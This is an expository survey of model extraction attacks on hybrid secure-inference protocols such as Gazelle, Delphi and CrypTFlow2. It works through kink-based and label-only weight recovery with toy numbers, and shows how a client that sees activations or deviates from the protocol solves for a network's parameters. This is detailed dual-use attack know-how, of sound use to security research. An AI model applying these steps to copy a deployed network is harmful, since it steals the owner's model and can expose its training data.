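# Model extraction attacks against hybrid secure-inference protocols for neural networks

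## How hybrid protocols run a network under encryption (2017–2020)

Secure inference is a set of cryptographic methods for running a neural network when one party holds the input, another holds the network, and neither will share what it holds. For example, the client might have a medical image, and the server a network that diagnoses such images. The client receives a prediction, and the server learns nothing about the image. The client should also learn nothing about the network beyond what the prediction reveals. A hybrid protocol combines two kinds of cryptography to do this. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, for the network's linear layers. For the rest, it uses two-party computation, in which two machines jointly evaluate a function without revealing their inputs to each other.

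Model extraction is the copying of a network by someone who can only query it. A query is one complete inference, from the client's input to the revealed output. Any prediction service faces this risk, whether or not it uses encryption. Hybrid protocols add another risk because the client performs intermediate steps of the computation, and most of their security proofs assume that the client follows the protocol. Since 2021, researchers have published attacks in which the client deviates from the protocol and recovers the network's parameters, often with far fewer queries than an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs would need.

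*Gazelle* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) illustrates the need for such a protocol with a hospital that has trained a network to detect diabetic retinopathy in retinal images and wants to sell access to it. If the hospital publishes the network, it can no longer sell access, and the parameters may reveal something about the patients whose images were used in training. If it runs an ordinary web service, users have to upload their own retinal images, and the hospital itself may not want to see them, since a data breach would make it liable. *Oblivious Neural Network Predictions via MiniONN transformations* (Liu, Juuti and colleagues, 2017) adds the case of spam and malware filters, where a copy of the network helps an adversary learn to evade it.

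### The network

A neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. A linear layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W and adds a list of biases b:

y = Wx + b

The server wants to protect the network's parameters, which are its weights and biases. Convolution, the main operation in image networks, slides a small filter of weights across the image and is also linear. Average-pooling is linear too, as is batch normalization after training. Two consecutive linear layers are equivalent to a single one, so *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) merges them and treats every network as alternating linear and non-linear layers.

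The usual non-linear layer is the ReLU, ReLU(y) = max(y, 0), which replaces each negative number with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Max-pooling divides a layer's numbers into small windows and keeps the largest in each. The secrecy of the parameters depends heavily on these layers. As Srinivasan, Lehmkuhl and colleagues point out in *Muse*, a network without non-linear layers would be a linear system, and a client could solve for it with one more query than the input has numbers.

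The values at the inputs and outputs of the layers are the network's activations. The last linear layer produces the logits, one score per class. A server can return the logits, the probabilities that the softmax function computes from them, or only the label, which is the class with the highest logit (found by an operation called argmax). Liu and colleagues note that a protocol can omit softmax and return the logits to the client, because softmax never changes the order of the scores. This simplifies the protocol, but precise scores give someone trying to copy the network much more information than a label does.

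### Whole numbers, shares and ciphertexts

Cryptographic tools work on whole numbers in a finite range, while networks use fractions. The standard fix is fixed-point encoding, which multiplies every value by the same constant and drops whatever remains after the decimal point. With the constant 16, 0.25 becomes 4 and 1.5 becomes 24. Their product, 96, has been scaled by 16 twice, so the protocol divides it by 16 to get 6, which represents the correct answer, 0.375.

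All arithmetic then runs modulo some number. The values form a field if that number is prime and a ring if it is a power of two. The upper half of the range stands for negative numbers, so 96 means −5 modulo 101. A result that grows past half the modulus wraps round and comes out wrong, so designers leave headroom. Juvekar and colleagues use a 20-bit modulus. *CrypTFlow2* (Rathee, Rathee and colleagues, 2020) typically uses 32 bits.

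Secret sharing splits a value between two parties. For example, 5 can be shared modulo 101 by giving the server a random number, say 40, and giving the client 5 − 40, which is 66 modulo 101. The two shares add up to 106, which is 5 modulo 101. Either share alone is a uniformly random number that reveals nothing about the 5. If both parties double their shares, the hidden value doubles. If one party adds 3 to its share, the hidden value rises by 3, and the other party cannot detect the change. The attacks of 2021 and 2022 start from this fact.

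Division is more awkward. If each party halves its share of 5 and rounds down, they hold 20 and 33. These add up to 53, which represents −48 modulo 101, but the right answer is 2. Several early systems settled for approximate division, and Rathee and colleagues object that such errors can accumulate until the secure result bears little relation to the true one. Their protocol adds correction terms, which the parties find by secure comparison, and its output matches an unencrypted fixed-point run bit for bit.

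An additively homomorphic encryption scheme lets anyone turn an encryption of 3 and an encryption of 5 into an encryption of 8 without the key. It also lets them multiply an encrypted number by a known one. These two operations are enough to compute a linear layer, because the server knows W and b and only x is secret. The schemes in use are based on lattice problems and pack many numbers into one ciphertext, so a single operation acts on all of them. Every ciphertext contains a little random noise, which grows with each operation and eventually makes decryption fail. Because the client holds the decryption key, the scheme must also have function privacy, which means that the client can learn the result of the server's formula from the reply but nothing else about the formula.

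In oblivious transfer, a sender holds several messages and a receiver picks one by its number. The receiver learns only that message, and the sender does not learn which one the receiver picked.

A garbled circuit, invented by Andrew Yao, lets two parties evaluate any function that can be written as a circuit of logic gates. One party gives every wire two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts each gate's truth table so that a pair of input labels unlocks exactly one output label. The other party starts with one label per input wire and evaluates the circuit gate by gate, without learning which bits the intermediate labels represent. It gets the labels for its own input bits by oblivious transfer, which hides those bits from the party that built the circuit.

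### One layer in small numbers

This example uses a network small enough to check by hand, with arithmetic modulo 101. The client's input is (3, 5). The rows of the server's first weight matrix are (2, −1) and (−4, 1), and its biases are (4, 2). Without encryption, the linear layer would output (5, −5), which the ReLU would turn into (5, 0). The hybrid protocol, as Chen and Fan write it out, reaches the same result as follows.

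1. The client encrypts 3 and 5 under its own key and sends the ciphertexts.
2. The server computes 2·3 − 1·5 + 4 and −4·3 + 1·5 + 2 on the ciphertexts. It now holds encryptions of 5 and −5, which it cannot read. The client could read them, though, so the server draws a random mask, (40, 70), and subtracts it under encryption before sending anything back.
3. The client decrypts and finds 66 and 26, which are 5 − 40 and −5 − 70 modulo 101. The two parties now hold secret shares of the activations: (66, 26) on the client's side and (40, 70) on the server's.
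4. The parties compute the ReLU jointly. In Gazelle a garbled circuit does this in three stages. It adds the shares and reduces the sum (66 + 40 gives 5, and 26 + 70 gives 96). It compares each sum with half the modulus, keeps the 5, and replaces the 96, a negative number, with 0. Then it hides the results behind a fresh mask from the server, say (90, 13). The client comes away with 16 and 88, which are 5 − 90 and 0 − 13.
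5. The client encrypts 16 and 88 and sends them. The server adds 90 and 13 under encryption and obtains encryptions of 5 and 0, the input to the next linear layer.

Let the second layer have the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2) and the biases (−2, 6). The logits are then 13 and 11. If the service returns logits, the server sends its final shares to the client, which adds them to its own. If it returns labels, the parties run one more joint computation for the argmax, and the client learns only that the first class has the larger logit.

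The re-encryption in step 5 produces a fresh ciphertext with hardly any noise, so noise never accumulates from one layer to the next and the server can use a network of any depth. Fully homomorphic schemes need a computationally intensive procedure called bootstrapping for this, and Juvekar and colleagues describe the round trip through the client as an interactive version of it. Re-encryption also means that at every non-linear layer the client supplies two sets of shares that the server cannot inspect, one that it feeds into the joint computation and one that it encrypts afterwards.

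### Why designers mixed the two techniques

Homomorphic encryption could in principle run a whole network. CryptoNets (2016) did this by replacing the ReLU with squaring, because homomorphic schemes handle multiplication more easily than comparison. The owner then has to retrain the network with the new function, which may reduce accuracy, and each further multiplication in sequence increases the computation the encryption requires. Chen and Fan put the practical limit for such schemes at three or four layers. Garbled circuits can also run a whole network alone, as in the DeepSecure system. But a fully connected layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs contains a million multiplications, each of which turns into gates that one party must send to the other, whereas a ReLU layer needs only one small circuit per activation.

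Gazelle uses homomorphic encryption for linear layers and garbled circuits for nonlinear ones. On a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, Juvekar and colleagues report an end-to-end latency of 30 milliseconds and 0.05 megabytes of online traffic, compared with 297.5 seconds and 372 megabytes for CryptoNets.

MiniONN, a year earlier, had combined the same techniques but used homomorphic encryption only in a preparatory phase, before the client's input exists. For the first row of the toy network, (2, −1), the client draws a random pair such as (10, 7). A homomorphic step then gives the server 50 and the client 64, which add up to 2·10 − 7 = 13 modulo 101. When the real input (3, 5) arrives, the client sends only the differences 3 − 10 and 5 − 7, which reveal nothing because the random pair hides the input. The server computes 2·(−7) − (−2) + 4 + 50 = 42. Adding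 the client's 64 gives 5 modulo 101, as before. No encryption takes place while the client waits for the linear layer. The ReLU still goes through a garbled circuit. On a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, Juvekar and colleagues measured 6.2 gigabytes of traffic and 72 seconds for MiniONN, against 0.3 gigabytes and 3.6 seconds for Gazelle.

In *Delphi*, Mishra, Lehmkuhl and colleagues (2020) returned to preparing in advance. Both the homomorphic encryption and the garbling happen before the input arrives, with the server building the circuits and the client collecting its labels. Mishra and colleagues report predictions 22 times faster than the best earlier system.

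CrypTFlow2, from Microsoft Research in the same year, dropped garbled circuits. Computing ReLU requires the sign of a hidden number, which the protocol gets from a comparison. Take four-bit numbers, modulo 16, and let the parties hold 6 and 5, two shares of 11, which represents −5. In binary the shares are 0110 and 0101. The sign of the hidden number is its top bit, which depends on the top bits of the shares (here 0 and 0) and on whether adding the lower three bits produces a carry. It does if 6 + 5 exceeds 7, or equivalently if 7 − 6 is less than 5. One party can compute 7 − 6 alone, and the other already holds 5. Comparing these numbers privately is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without disclosing their wealth. The protocol cuts both numbers into blocks of a few bits. For each block, one party prepares a table of masked answers covering every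 value the other's block could have, and the other picks its entry by oblivious transfer. The parties then combine the answers in a tree, using the rule that a number is smaller if its upper half is smaller, or if the upper halves are equal and its lower half is smaller.

For 32-bit numbers modulo a power of two, Rathee and colleagues count 3,298 bits of communication per ReLU in CrypTFlow2, compared with 32,256 for a garbled circuit. Modulo a 32-bit prime, the figures are 5,288 and 72,960. CrypTFlow2 needs more rounds of messages, seven or nine instead of two. Rathee and colleagues built one version of the linear layers on homomorphic encryption and another on oblivious transfer. Only the homomorphic version is a hybrid protocol in the sense used here, and it was always faster than the other over a wide-area network. CrypTFlow2 was the first system to run networks the size of ResNet-50,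 a standard image classifier, securely between two parties.

Those ReLU figures also show why the choice of modulus matters. Packing numbers into separate slots of a ciphertext, as Gazelle does, requires a prime modulus of a special form, which makes the non-linear layers less efficient. Cheetah, a protocol from 2022, instead writes the numbers into the coefficients of a polynomial, so that multiplying two polynomials computes the convolution with no restriction on the modulus. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *OptiPrime*, still treat Cheetah as the main system to improve on. They identify one weakness: most coefficients in the ciphertexts it sends back contain nothing useful.

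| Protocol | Linear layers | When the encryption happens | Non-linear layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniONN (2017) | Homomorphic encryption, then plain arithmetic on shares | Before the input arrives | Garbled circuits |
| Gazelle (2018) | Homomorphic encryption | During the query | Garbled circuits |
| Delphi (2020) | Homomorphic encryption, then plain arithmetic on shares | Before the input arrives | Garbled circuits |
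| CrypTFlow2 (2020) | Homomorphic encryption, or oblivious transfer in a second version | During the query | Comparison by oblivious transfer |
| Cheetah (2022) | Homomorphic encryption with polynomial coefficients | During the query | Comparison by oblivious transfer |

These differences matter less to an attacker than what the designs have in common. After every layer, the client holds an additive share of the activations, and the next step uses whatever share the client supplies. Srinivasan and colleagues name CrypTFlow2, Delphi, Gazelle and MiniONN as protocols of this type, along with SecureML and EzPC.

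### What the security proofs promise

All five protocols have proofs of semi-honest security. The usual definition, as given by Rathee and colleagues, compares a real situation with an ideal one. In the real situation, the client and server run the protocol while an adversary with limited computing power controls one of them. The adversary picks its party at the start, follows every instruction, and studies everything that party sees. In the ideal situation, the client and server give their inputs to a trusted third party, which does the computation and returns the output. The protocol is secure if, for every such adversary, a simulator in the ideal situation can produce results that nobody can tell apart from the real ones. A client that follows the protocol could therefore have made up everything it saw from its own input and output.

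In the toy run, the client saw 66, 26, 16 and 88. All four are uniformly random, so a simulator can generate them by drawing random numbers. Liu and colleagues use a similar argument to prove their preparatory phase secure against the client. Their simulator gives the client an encryption of zeros in place of the encrypted weights, and the client, which lacks the key, cannot tell the difference.

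Even when the client follows the protocol, the security guarantee does not cover what the outputs reveal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a client can use the service as an oracle and extract an equivalent or nearly equivalent network from the answers, and they suggest that the server limit the number of requests each client can make. The guarantee also does not cover all of the network's architecture. Gazelle reveals the number of layers and the size of each, but hides the filter sizes and which layers are convolutional. MiniONN reveals the filter sizes too, and Yu and colleagues treat the architecture as public. An attacker can usually start from a known architecture, with only the parameters missing.

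The more important condition is that adversaries follow the protocol. The proofs are correct, but they do not cover a client who feeds 73 into the garbled circuit when it should have fed 66.

Malicious security protects against an adversary who controls either party and may send anything at any time. Protocols with malicious security existed well before 2017, but designers passed them over mainly because they were slow. Srinivasan and colleagues divide the earlier two-party work into fast, specialized protocols with semi-honest security and slow, general-purpose ones with malicious security. The gap was narrower when a third party helped. *CrypTFlow* (2019), the predecessor of CrypTFlow2, classified ImageNet photographs among three parties in about 30 seconds with semi-honest security and about two minutes with malicious security. But a helper who can be trusted not to collude with either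 side is hard to find in practice. *CrypTFlow* also reported that existing maliciously secure protocols were at least ten times slower than its own.

Assuming that both parties follow the protocol makes it faster, but the assumption is much more plausible for the server than for the client. Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) relay the argument in *SIMC 2.0* that the server is usually a fixed machine maintained by a reputable organization, while the clients may number in the thousands and can be anybody. Srinivasan and colleagues add that clients can stay anonymous. Clients also have the most to gain from a copy of the network. This difference led to an intermediate notion called client-malicious security, in which the server follows the protocol and the client may deviate from it in any way. It has less overhead than full malicious security, though the first protocol to offer it still needed about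 20 times as much communication as Delphi in the preparatory phase.

Semi-honest security is still the default. Yu and colleagues adopted it in 2026 as the field's standard model, for a system that runs ResNet-18 in 2.9 seconds and ResNet-50 in 14.6 seconds. Two of them, Si Chen and Junfeng Fan, had published an extraction attack on such protocols in 2022.

### Degrees of theft

"Extracting a model" can refer to several different goals, and the number of queries an attack uses is meaningful only relative to its goal. Chen and Fan classify these goals using a scheme from earlier work on unencrypted services.

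Exact extraction recovers all the actual parameters, up to numerical error. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs cannot do this, because different parameters can give the same outputs for every input. In the toy example, we can double the first row of the first matrix and its bias, to (4, −2) and 8, and halve the first column of the second matrix, to 1.5 and 0.5. The first activation rises from 5 to 10, but the logits are still 13 and 11, and the outputs for every other input also stay the same. Swapping the two hidden activations along with their weights doesn't change the outputs either. A client in a hybrid protocol can get around this because it handles shares of the activations.

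The goal of functionally equivalent extraction is a network whose outputs are identical to the original's, though its parameters may be rescaled and reordered. A black-box attack, which uses only chosen inputs and their outputs, cannot recover more than this.

Fidelity extraction is a weaker goal. The attacker wants a copy that agrees with the original as often as possible, by some chosen measure of similarity, on inputs from a particular distribution, such as the kind of photographs the service normally receives. The copy may behave differently on other inputs, and its parameters need not resemble the original's. An attacker who cares even less about matching the original can aim for task accuracy, which requires only a network that does the job at least as well and can be right where the original is wrong.

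## Stealing a model through ordinary queries: the baseline

Encryption cannot stop black-box extraction, because the client is entitled to the output and the output depends on the parameters. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) point out that designers of secure inference excluded this leakage from their guarantees but often assumed it was small, and they conclude that this assumption is false. The slides for their conference talk end by citing another talk, "Don't put neural networks in your ideal functionalities". An ideal functionality is the task that the trusted third party performs in the security definition.

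Labels reveal much less than logits. According to the formula in *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026), a label carries at most 3.3 bits of information when there are ten classes and at most 10 bits when there are a thousand. Determining a weight to 20 bits therefore takes at least six labels on average from a ten-class model, and real attacks need far more.

### How a kink reveals the weights

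A neuron is one ReLU together with the weights and bias that feed it. As long as no neuron switches on or off, a ReLU network is a linear function of its input, so the output changes at a constant rate along any straight line. The rate changes abruptly where the input to a neuron's ReLU crosses zero, and black-box attacks look for these kinks.

For example, take one neuron from the toy network, in ordinary arithmetic:

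f(x₁, x₂) = 3·ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 4) − 2

The attacker knows this form but none of the five numbers in it, and can query f wherever it likes.

1. It holds x₁ at 3 and varies x₂. Near x₂ = 5 the output is 13 and falls by 3 per unit. Near x₂ = 20 the output is −2 and flat. The two straight lines meet at x₂ = 10, and a query there returns −2, as predicted, so the neuron switches at (3, 10). If there were several kinks in between, the prediction would normally fail, and the attacker would halve the interval and try again.
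2. It measures the slope on both sides of that point. Raising x₁ increases the output by 6 per unit, and lowering x₁ does nothing, so the slope changes by 6. For x₂ the slope changes by 3. The weights therefore have sizes in the ratio 2 to 1.
3. It moves x₁ and x₂ together. If the weights had the same sign, the slope would change by 6 + 3 = 9. It changes by 3, so the signs are opposite, and the weights are proportional to (2, −1).
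4. The neuron's input is zero at (3, 10), so 2·3 − 10 + b = 0 and the bias b is 4.
5. The numbers (−2, 1, −4) would put the kink in the same place. But the output varies only on the side where 2x₁ − x₂ + 4 is positive, which rules them out.
6. The rest is a linear problem. The neuron's output is 5 when f is 13 and 0 when f is −2, which gives the remaining numbers, 3 and −2.

With more neurons, the slope on each side of the kink includes contributions from all the active ones. Subtracting one slope from the other leaves only the contribution of the neuron that switched. Step 5 becomes harder because neither side is flat any more. In simple cases, Carlini and colleagues solve this by finding one input that raises only this neuron's value and another that lowers only this value. The input that leaves the output unchanged is on the side where the neuron is off.

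### What no query can determine

Exact extraction remains impossible because rescaling or reordering the neurons leaves every output unchanged. But these symmetries hide very little about the weights. A network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output has 100,480 parameters by Carlini and colleagues' count, and rescaling leaves only 128 numbers undetermined. There may be other symmetries too, since Carlini and colleagues found some copies whose weights they could not align with the original's, even though the outputs matched almost perfectly.

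Labels leave more of the model undetermined. Biswas and colleagues note that the label stays the same if all logits are multiplied by the same positive factor, or if the same amount is added to each. Logits of 13 and 11 give the same label as 26 and 22, or 113 and 111. The added amount can depend on the input, so labels cannot uniquely determine the last layer's weights.

### Attacks that use the logits (2016–2020)

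In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regression models and decision trees from prediction services that returned precise confidence scores. Logistic regression has a single linear layer, so an attacker can find its parameters by solving a system of linear equations. According to Chen and Fan, these attacks needed 0.5 to 5 queries per parameter with logits, and 20 to 50 per parameter for a linear model that returns only labels.

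Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, turned the kink method into a working attack on networks with one hidden layer. Rolnick and Kording extended it to two hidden layers in the same year, using millions of queries. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov then made it much more precise and extended it to three hidden layers. The table gives their measurements of all three attacks. A network written 784-32-1 has 784 inputs, 32 hidden neurons and one output. The error is an upper bound on how much the copy's output can differ from the original's for any input.

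| Network | Parameters | Attack | Queries | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Jagielski and colleagues | 300,000 | 23 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Carlini and colleagues | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | 1.2 million | 34 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Carlini and colleagues | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Rolnick and Kording | 4.2 million | 0.09 |
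| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Carlini and colleagues | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | Rolnick and Kording | 34 million | failed in ten attempts |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | Carlini and colleagues | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | Carlini and colleagues | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | Carlini and colleagues | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

Carlini and colleagues' attack took less than an hour on the largest of these networks and used about 30 queries per parameter. On the networks with two or three hidden layers, it used between 92 and 334 queries per parameter. The 2021 Muse attack, which exploits a hybrid protocol, reportedly needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries.

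The 2020 attack assumes the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any input, and receives complete outputs computed in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. A client in a hybrid protocol can submit any input and often knows the architecture. But fixed-point encoding rounds away the tiny output differences the attack measures, so the attack would not work unchanged. Rounding is still not a dependable defence. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Noman and colleagues in which an adapted attack took larger steps and recovered the network from rounded outputs.

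There are also networks that no attack can recover efficiently. Jagielski and colleagues construct small networks of this kind, whose output is zero except inside a tiny box in the input space. An attacker has to find the box by trial and error, and the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates that define the box. The successful attacks all depend on trained networks not having this structure.

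### Why depth hurts

In a network with several hidden layers, a search along a line finds kinks from all of them, and the attacker cannot directly tell which layer caused each kink. Carlini and colleagues first treat every kink as if it came from the first layer and compute weights on that assumption. Two kinks from the same first-layer neuron give the same weights up to scale, while kinks from deeper layers give weights that match no others. Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, it can compute that layer's activations for any input and move on to the second.

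The attacker cannot set those activations freely, however. In the first layer it could change one input at a time, but now it has to move the input in random directions, compute how the activations respond, and solve a system of equations for the weights. On average, half the activations are zero at any given kink, and the weights attached to them have no effect there, so the attacker has to combine the weights recovered at several kinks of the same neuron.

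Errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer becomes 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can make the third impossible to recover, so Carlini and colleagues refine each layer before starting on the next. They had no efficient way to find the neurons' signs in networks whose layers widen, so they tried every combination. There are about a million combinations for a layer of 20 neurons, but far too many to try for a layer of 256.

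Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, removed this exponential search and reported results on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, note that the experiment took the sizes of the weights as known and recovered only the signs. In practice, the methods for recovering the sizes failed after the third layer, because some of the systems of equations had too few independent equations and kinks from deeper layers were mistaken for kinks from the layer under attack.

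After fixing both problems, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues carried out the first complete polynomial-time attack, on networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. They recovered almost all the weights, with a relative output error of at most 0.04% on 73% of the input space. This is progress on depth, but the networks are very narrow. The network with the most inputs has about 25,000 parameters, 98% of them in the first layer.

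Other work has relaxed the assumptions made in 2020. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026), in *Model Extraction of Convolutional Neural Networks with Max-Pooling*, recovered weights from a compact convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, showed that an attacker can extract a small convolutional network without knowing its architecture. The pattern of zeros in the recovered weights reveals the filter sizes and much of the rest of the architecture. With logits, the full attack on one such network took about 1.5 million queries, and finding the architecture required no extra queries. Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, reported that smooth activation functions do not effectively protect against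 black-box recovery, although Carlini and colleagues had thought that replacing the ReLU with one would stop their attack. They also reported that keeping the function secret does not effectively protect the network.

The first defence designed specifically against these attacks, TraintoDefend (2025), trains neurons to have similar weights so that they switch together and their kinks are harder to tell apart. Wu and colleagues found that such neurons can still switch separately. The existing attack had failed because it assigned two kinks to the same neuron when enough of their weights agreed. Comparing all the weights instead raised first-layer recovery from 0% to 100% on six protected networks.

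### Extraction from labels (2024–2026)

Until 2024, researchers working on these attacks regarded returning only the label as a defence, as Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) recount in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. Without logits, the attacker cannot measure a slope, but can still take two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halve the distance between them until reaching the decision boundary, where the label changes. In a ReLU network, this boundary consists of flat pieces, and the tilt of each piece reveals a combination of the weights of the neurons active there.

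Chen, Dong and colleagues recovered whole networks from such combinations, but the number of queries doubles with every additional neuron, so they attacked networks with many inputs and few neurons. One network, which distinguishes photographs of deer and dogs, has 6,149 parameters but only two hidden neurons, and they needed about 4.2 million queries to extract it. The attack also works only on networks with a single output.

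At Eurocrypt 2025, Carlini and co-authors presented an attack without the exponential cost. The decision boundary bends wherever a neuron switches on or off, and several bends from one neuron determine its weights up to scale. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026), Chen, Tang and colleagues point out that the 2025 experiments were a proof of concept that used inside access to the network, partly because sorting the bends by neuron would have taken weeks. Neurons that are active on every input are another obstacle because they cause no bends. Ito, Miura and Todo proposed a way of handling these neurons across layers. They also question the attack's polynomial cost in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025).

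Chen, Tang and colleagues cut the time needed to sort 2,000 bends from an estimated 847 hours with the 2025 method to about a minute. This let them attack a network with four hidden layers of 64 neurons using labels alone. The first layer took 21 million queries and the second took 1.8 billion. In the third, they recovered 26 of the 64 neurons after 4.9 billion queries. They also recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, with 2.1 billion queries. An earlier attack with logits needed 164 million. Those two layers have about 2,600 parameters, so the label-only attack used roughly 800,000 queries per parameter. At the 30 milliseconds that Gazelle needs to classify a handwritten digit, 2.1 billion consecutive queries would take two years.

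Their largest target had 3,072 inputs and more than 900,000 parameters. They recovered the first layer and 238 of the 256 neurons in the second, but they found the bends using the network's internal gradients, which a client cannot access.

### Substitute models

None of these label-only attacks has extracted a network close to the size of ResNet-50. A client that wants a working copy of such a network, but doesn't need its actual weights, can train a substitute. It sends the server inputs, records the answers, and trains its own network to reproduce them. According to Chen and Fan, the best methods need less than one query per parameter, even when the server returns only labels, and work on networks of any depth. Jagielski and colleagues trained substitutes with far fewer queries than there were examples in the original training set. This is possible because the attacker supplies its own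 images and training techniques, so the substitute learns only partly from the answers.

The result is fidelity extraction at best. Biswas and colleagues combined the two approaches by using inside access to the network to recover some of the weights, then training the rest on labels. On two small networks, the copies agreed with the originals on 98.9% to 99.9% of new inputs. Agreement stayed high even when the search for the neurons' signs had no access to the original weights and got more signs wrong. On two CIFAR-10 networks, agreement was only 56% and 58%.

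## First breaks: protocols that showed activations to the client (2018–2020)

Black-box extraction takes so many queries because the attacker has to infer the network's internal computation from its outputs. Between 2018 and 2020, several secure-inference systems revealed intermediate activations to the client to gain speed. They encrypted the linear layers as a hybrid protocol does, but instead of using two-party computation for the non-linear functions, they had the client decrypt the activations, compute the functions locally and encrypt the results again. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this design linear-only encryption. A client can recover the weights of such a network while following the protocol exactly.

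### What the shortcut saved

In the toy network, the shortcut leaves out the server's mask. The client sends encryptions of 3 and 5, and the server computes the first linear layer on them. The client then decrypts the true values, 5 and −5, instead of the random-looking shares 66 and 26 it would see in the hybrid protocol. It applies the ReLU, encrypts the results, 5 and 0, and sends them back for the second layer. This requires no garbled circuit or oblivious transfer, and the client can compute any non-linear function, including the sigmoid, which would need a large garbled circuit.

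*GELU-Net*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), has the client compute the activations. The system lets several clients train a shared network on private data, and it can also run inference. They measured 8.9 milliseconds for an activation computed by the client, including communication and encryption, compared with 90.6 milliseconds under fully homomorphic encryption for the squaring function that CryptoNets uses in place of the ReLU.

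*BAYHENN* (Xie, Wu and Sun, 2019) compared four systems running LeNet-5 on handwritten digits over a 100 Mbps connection. The paper's own system, also called BAYHENN, uses the same shortcut with an added protection.

| System | Client sees activations | Accuracy | Time per query | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CryptoNets | No | 96.09% | 3,593 s | 595.5 MB |
| GELU-Net | Yes | 99.05% | 107.5 s | 0.83 MB |
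| Gazelle | No | 99.05% | 6.29 s | 77.95 MB |
| BAYHENN | Yes | 98.93% | 1.36 s | 0.81 MB |

Sending data, mostly garbled circuits, took more than 90% of Gazelle's time in this test. GELU-Net sent about a hundredth as much data as Gazelle but was slower because its older encryption scheme, Paillier, cannot pack many numbers into one ciphertext as BAYHENN's scheme does.

The shortcut also made larger networks feasible. *nGraph-HE2* (Boemer, Cammarota and colleagues at Intel, 2019) used a "client-aided model" to run MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on full-size ImageNet photographs. A batch of 4,096 images took about 26 minutes over a local network, or 381 milliseconds per image, with 60.4% accuracy. Boemer and colleagues knew of no earlier network run on ImageNet under homomorphic encryption. They acknowledged that showing activations to the client could leak information about the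 model, and described the approach as a placeholder for more secure versions.

### Solving for the weights

A client that sees the activations knows the input x and output y of every linear layer. The only unknowns in y = Wx + b are then W and b, and the equation is linear in both.

Suppose a layer has n inputs. Each of its outputs depends on n weights and one bias, so the client needs n + 1 input-output pairs to determine them. It writes the inputs as the rows of a matrix A, with a 1 at the end of each row to account for the bias, and the outputs as the rows of a matrix Y. The least-squares solution is

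P = (AᵀA)⁻¹AᵀY

Each column of P contains the weights and the bias for one output. The formula works if n + 1 rows of A are linearly independent. With n + 1 independent pairs and no rounding, it gives the parameters exactly. With more pairs, it gives the parameters that minimize the sum of squared errors, so small errors from fixed-point encoding or approximate encryption tend to average out.

For the first layer of the toy network, three queries are enough:

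| Client's input | Decrypted output of layer 1 |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (6, −2) |
| (0, 1) | (3, 3) |

The first query returns the biases, (4, 2). Subtracting them from the second output gives the first column of W, (2, −4). Subtracting them from the third gives the second column, (−1, 1). The rows of W are therefore (2, −1) and (−4, 1), as expected. The least-squares formula gives the same answer.

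The same queries also provide input-output pairs for the second layer, whose inputs are the ReLU outputs that the client computed itself. These activations are (4, 2), (6, 0) and (3, 3), and the logits are (12, 14), (16, 12) and (10, 15). The three pairs are not enough to determine the layer's weights and biases, because the two activations add up to 6 in each pair, so the rows of A are not independent. For the first logit, the weights (4, 2) with a bias of −8 fit as well as the true weights (3, 1) with a bias of −2. A fourth query with the input (3, 5) resolves the ambiguity, since its activations are (5, 0) and its first logit is 13, whereas the false solution would give 12.

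A client that follows the protocol cannot choose the inputs to the deeper layers directly, but it can vary its own input until it has enough independent pairs. It cannot recover the weights attached to the output of a hidden neuron that never activates, because those weights never have any effect. A client that cheats can skip the ReLU and encrypt (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every layer, which makes each layer as easy to extract as the first.

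Because every query yields an input-output pair for every layer, deeper networks require few additional queries. The layer with the most inputs sets the minimum number of queries. For the 784-128-1 network that Carlini and colleagues extracted with 3.0 million black-box queries, the minimum would be 785. The extraction would also be exact, because the client sees the activations at their true scale and in their true order.

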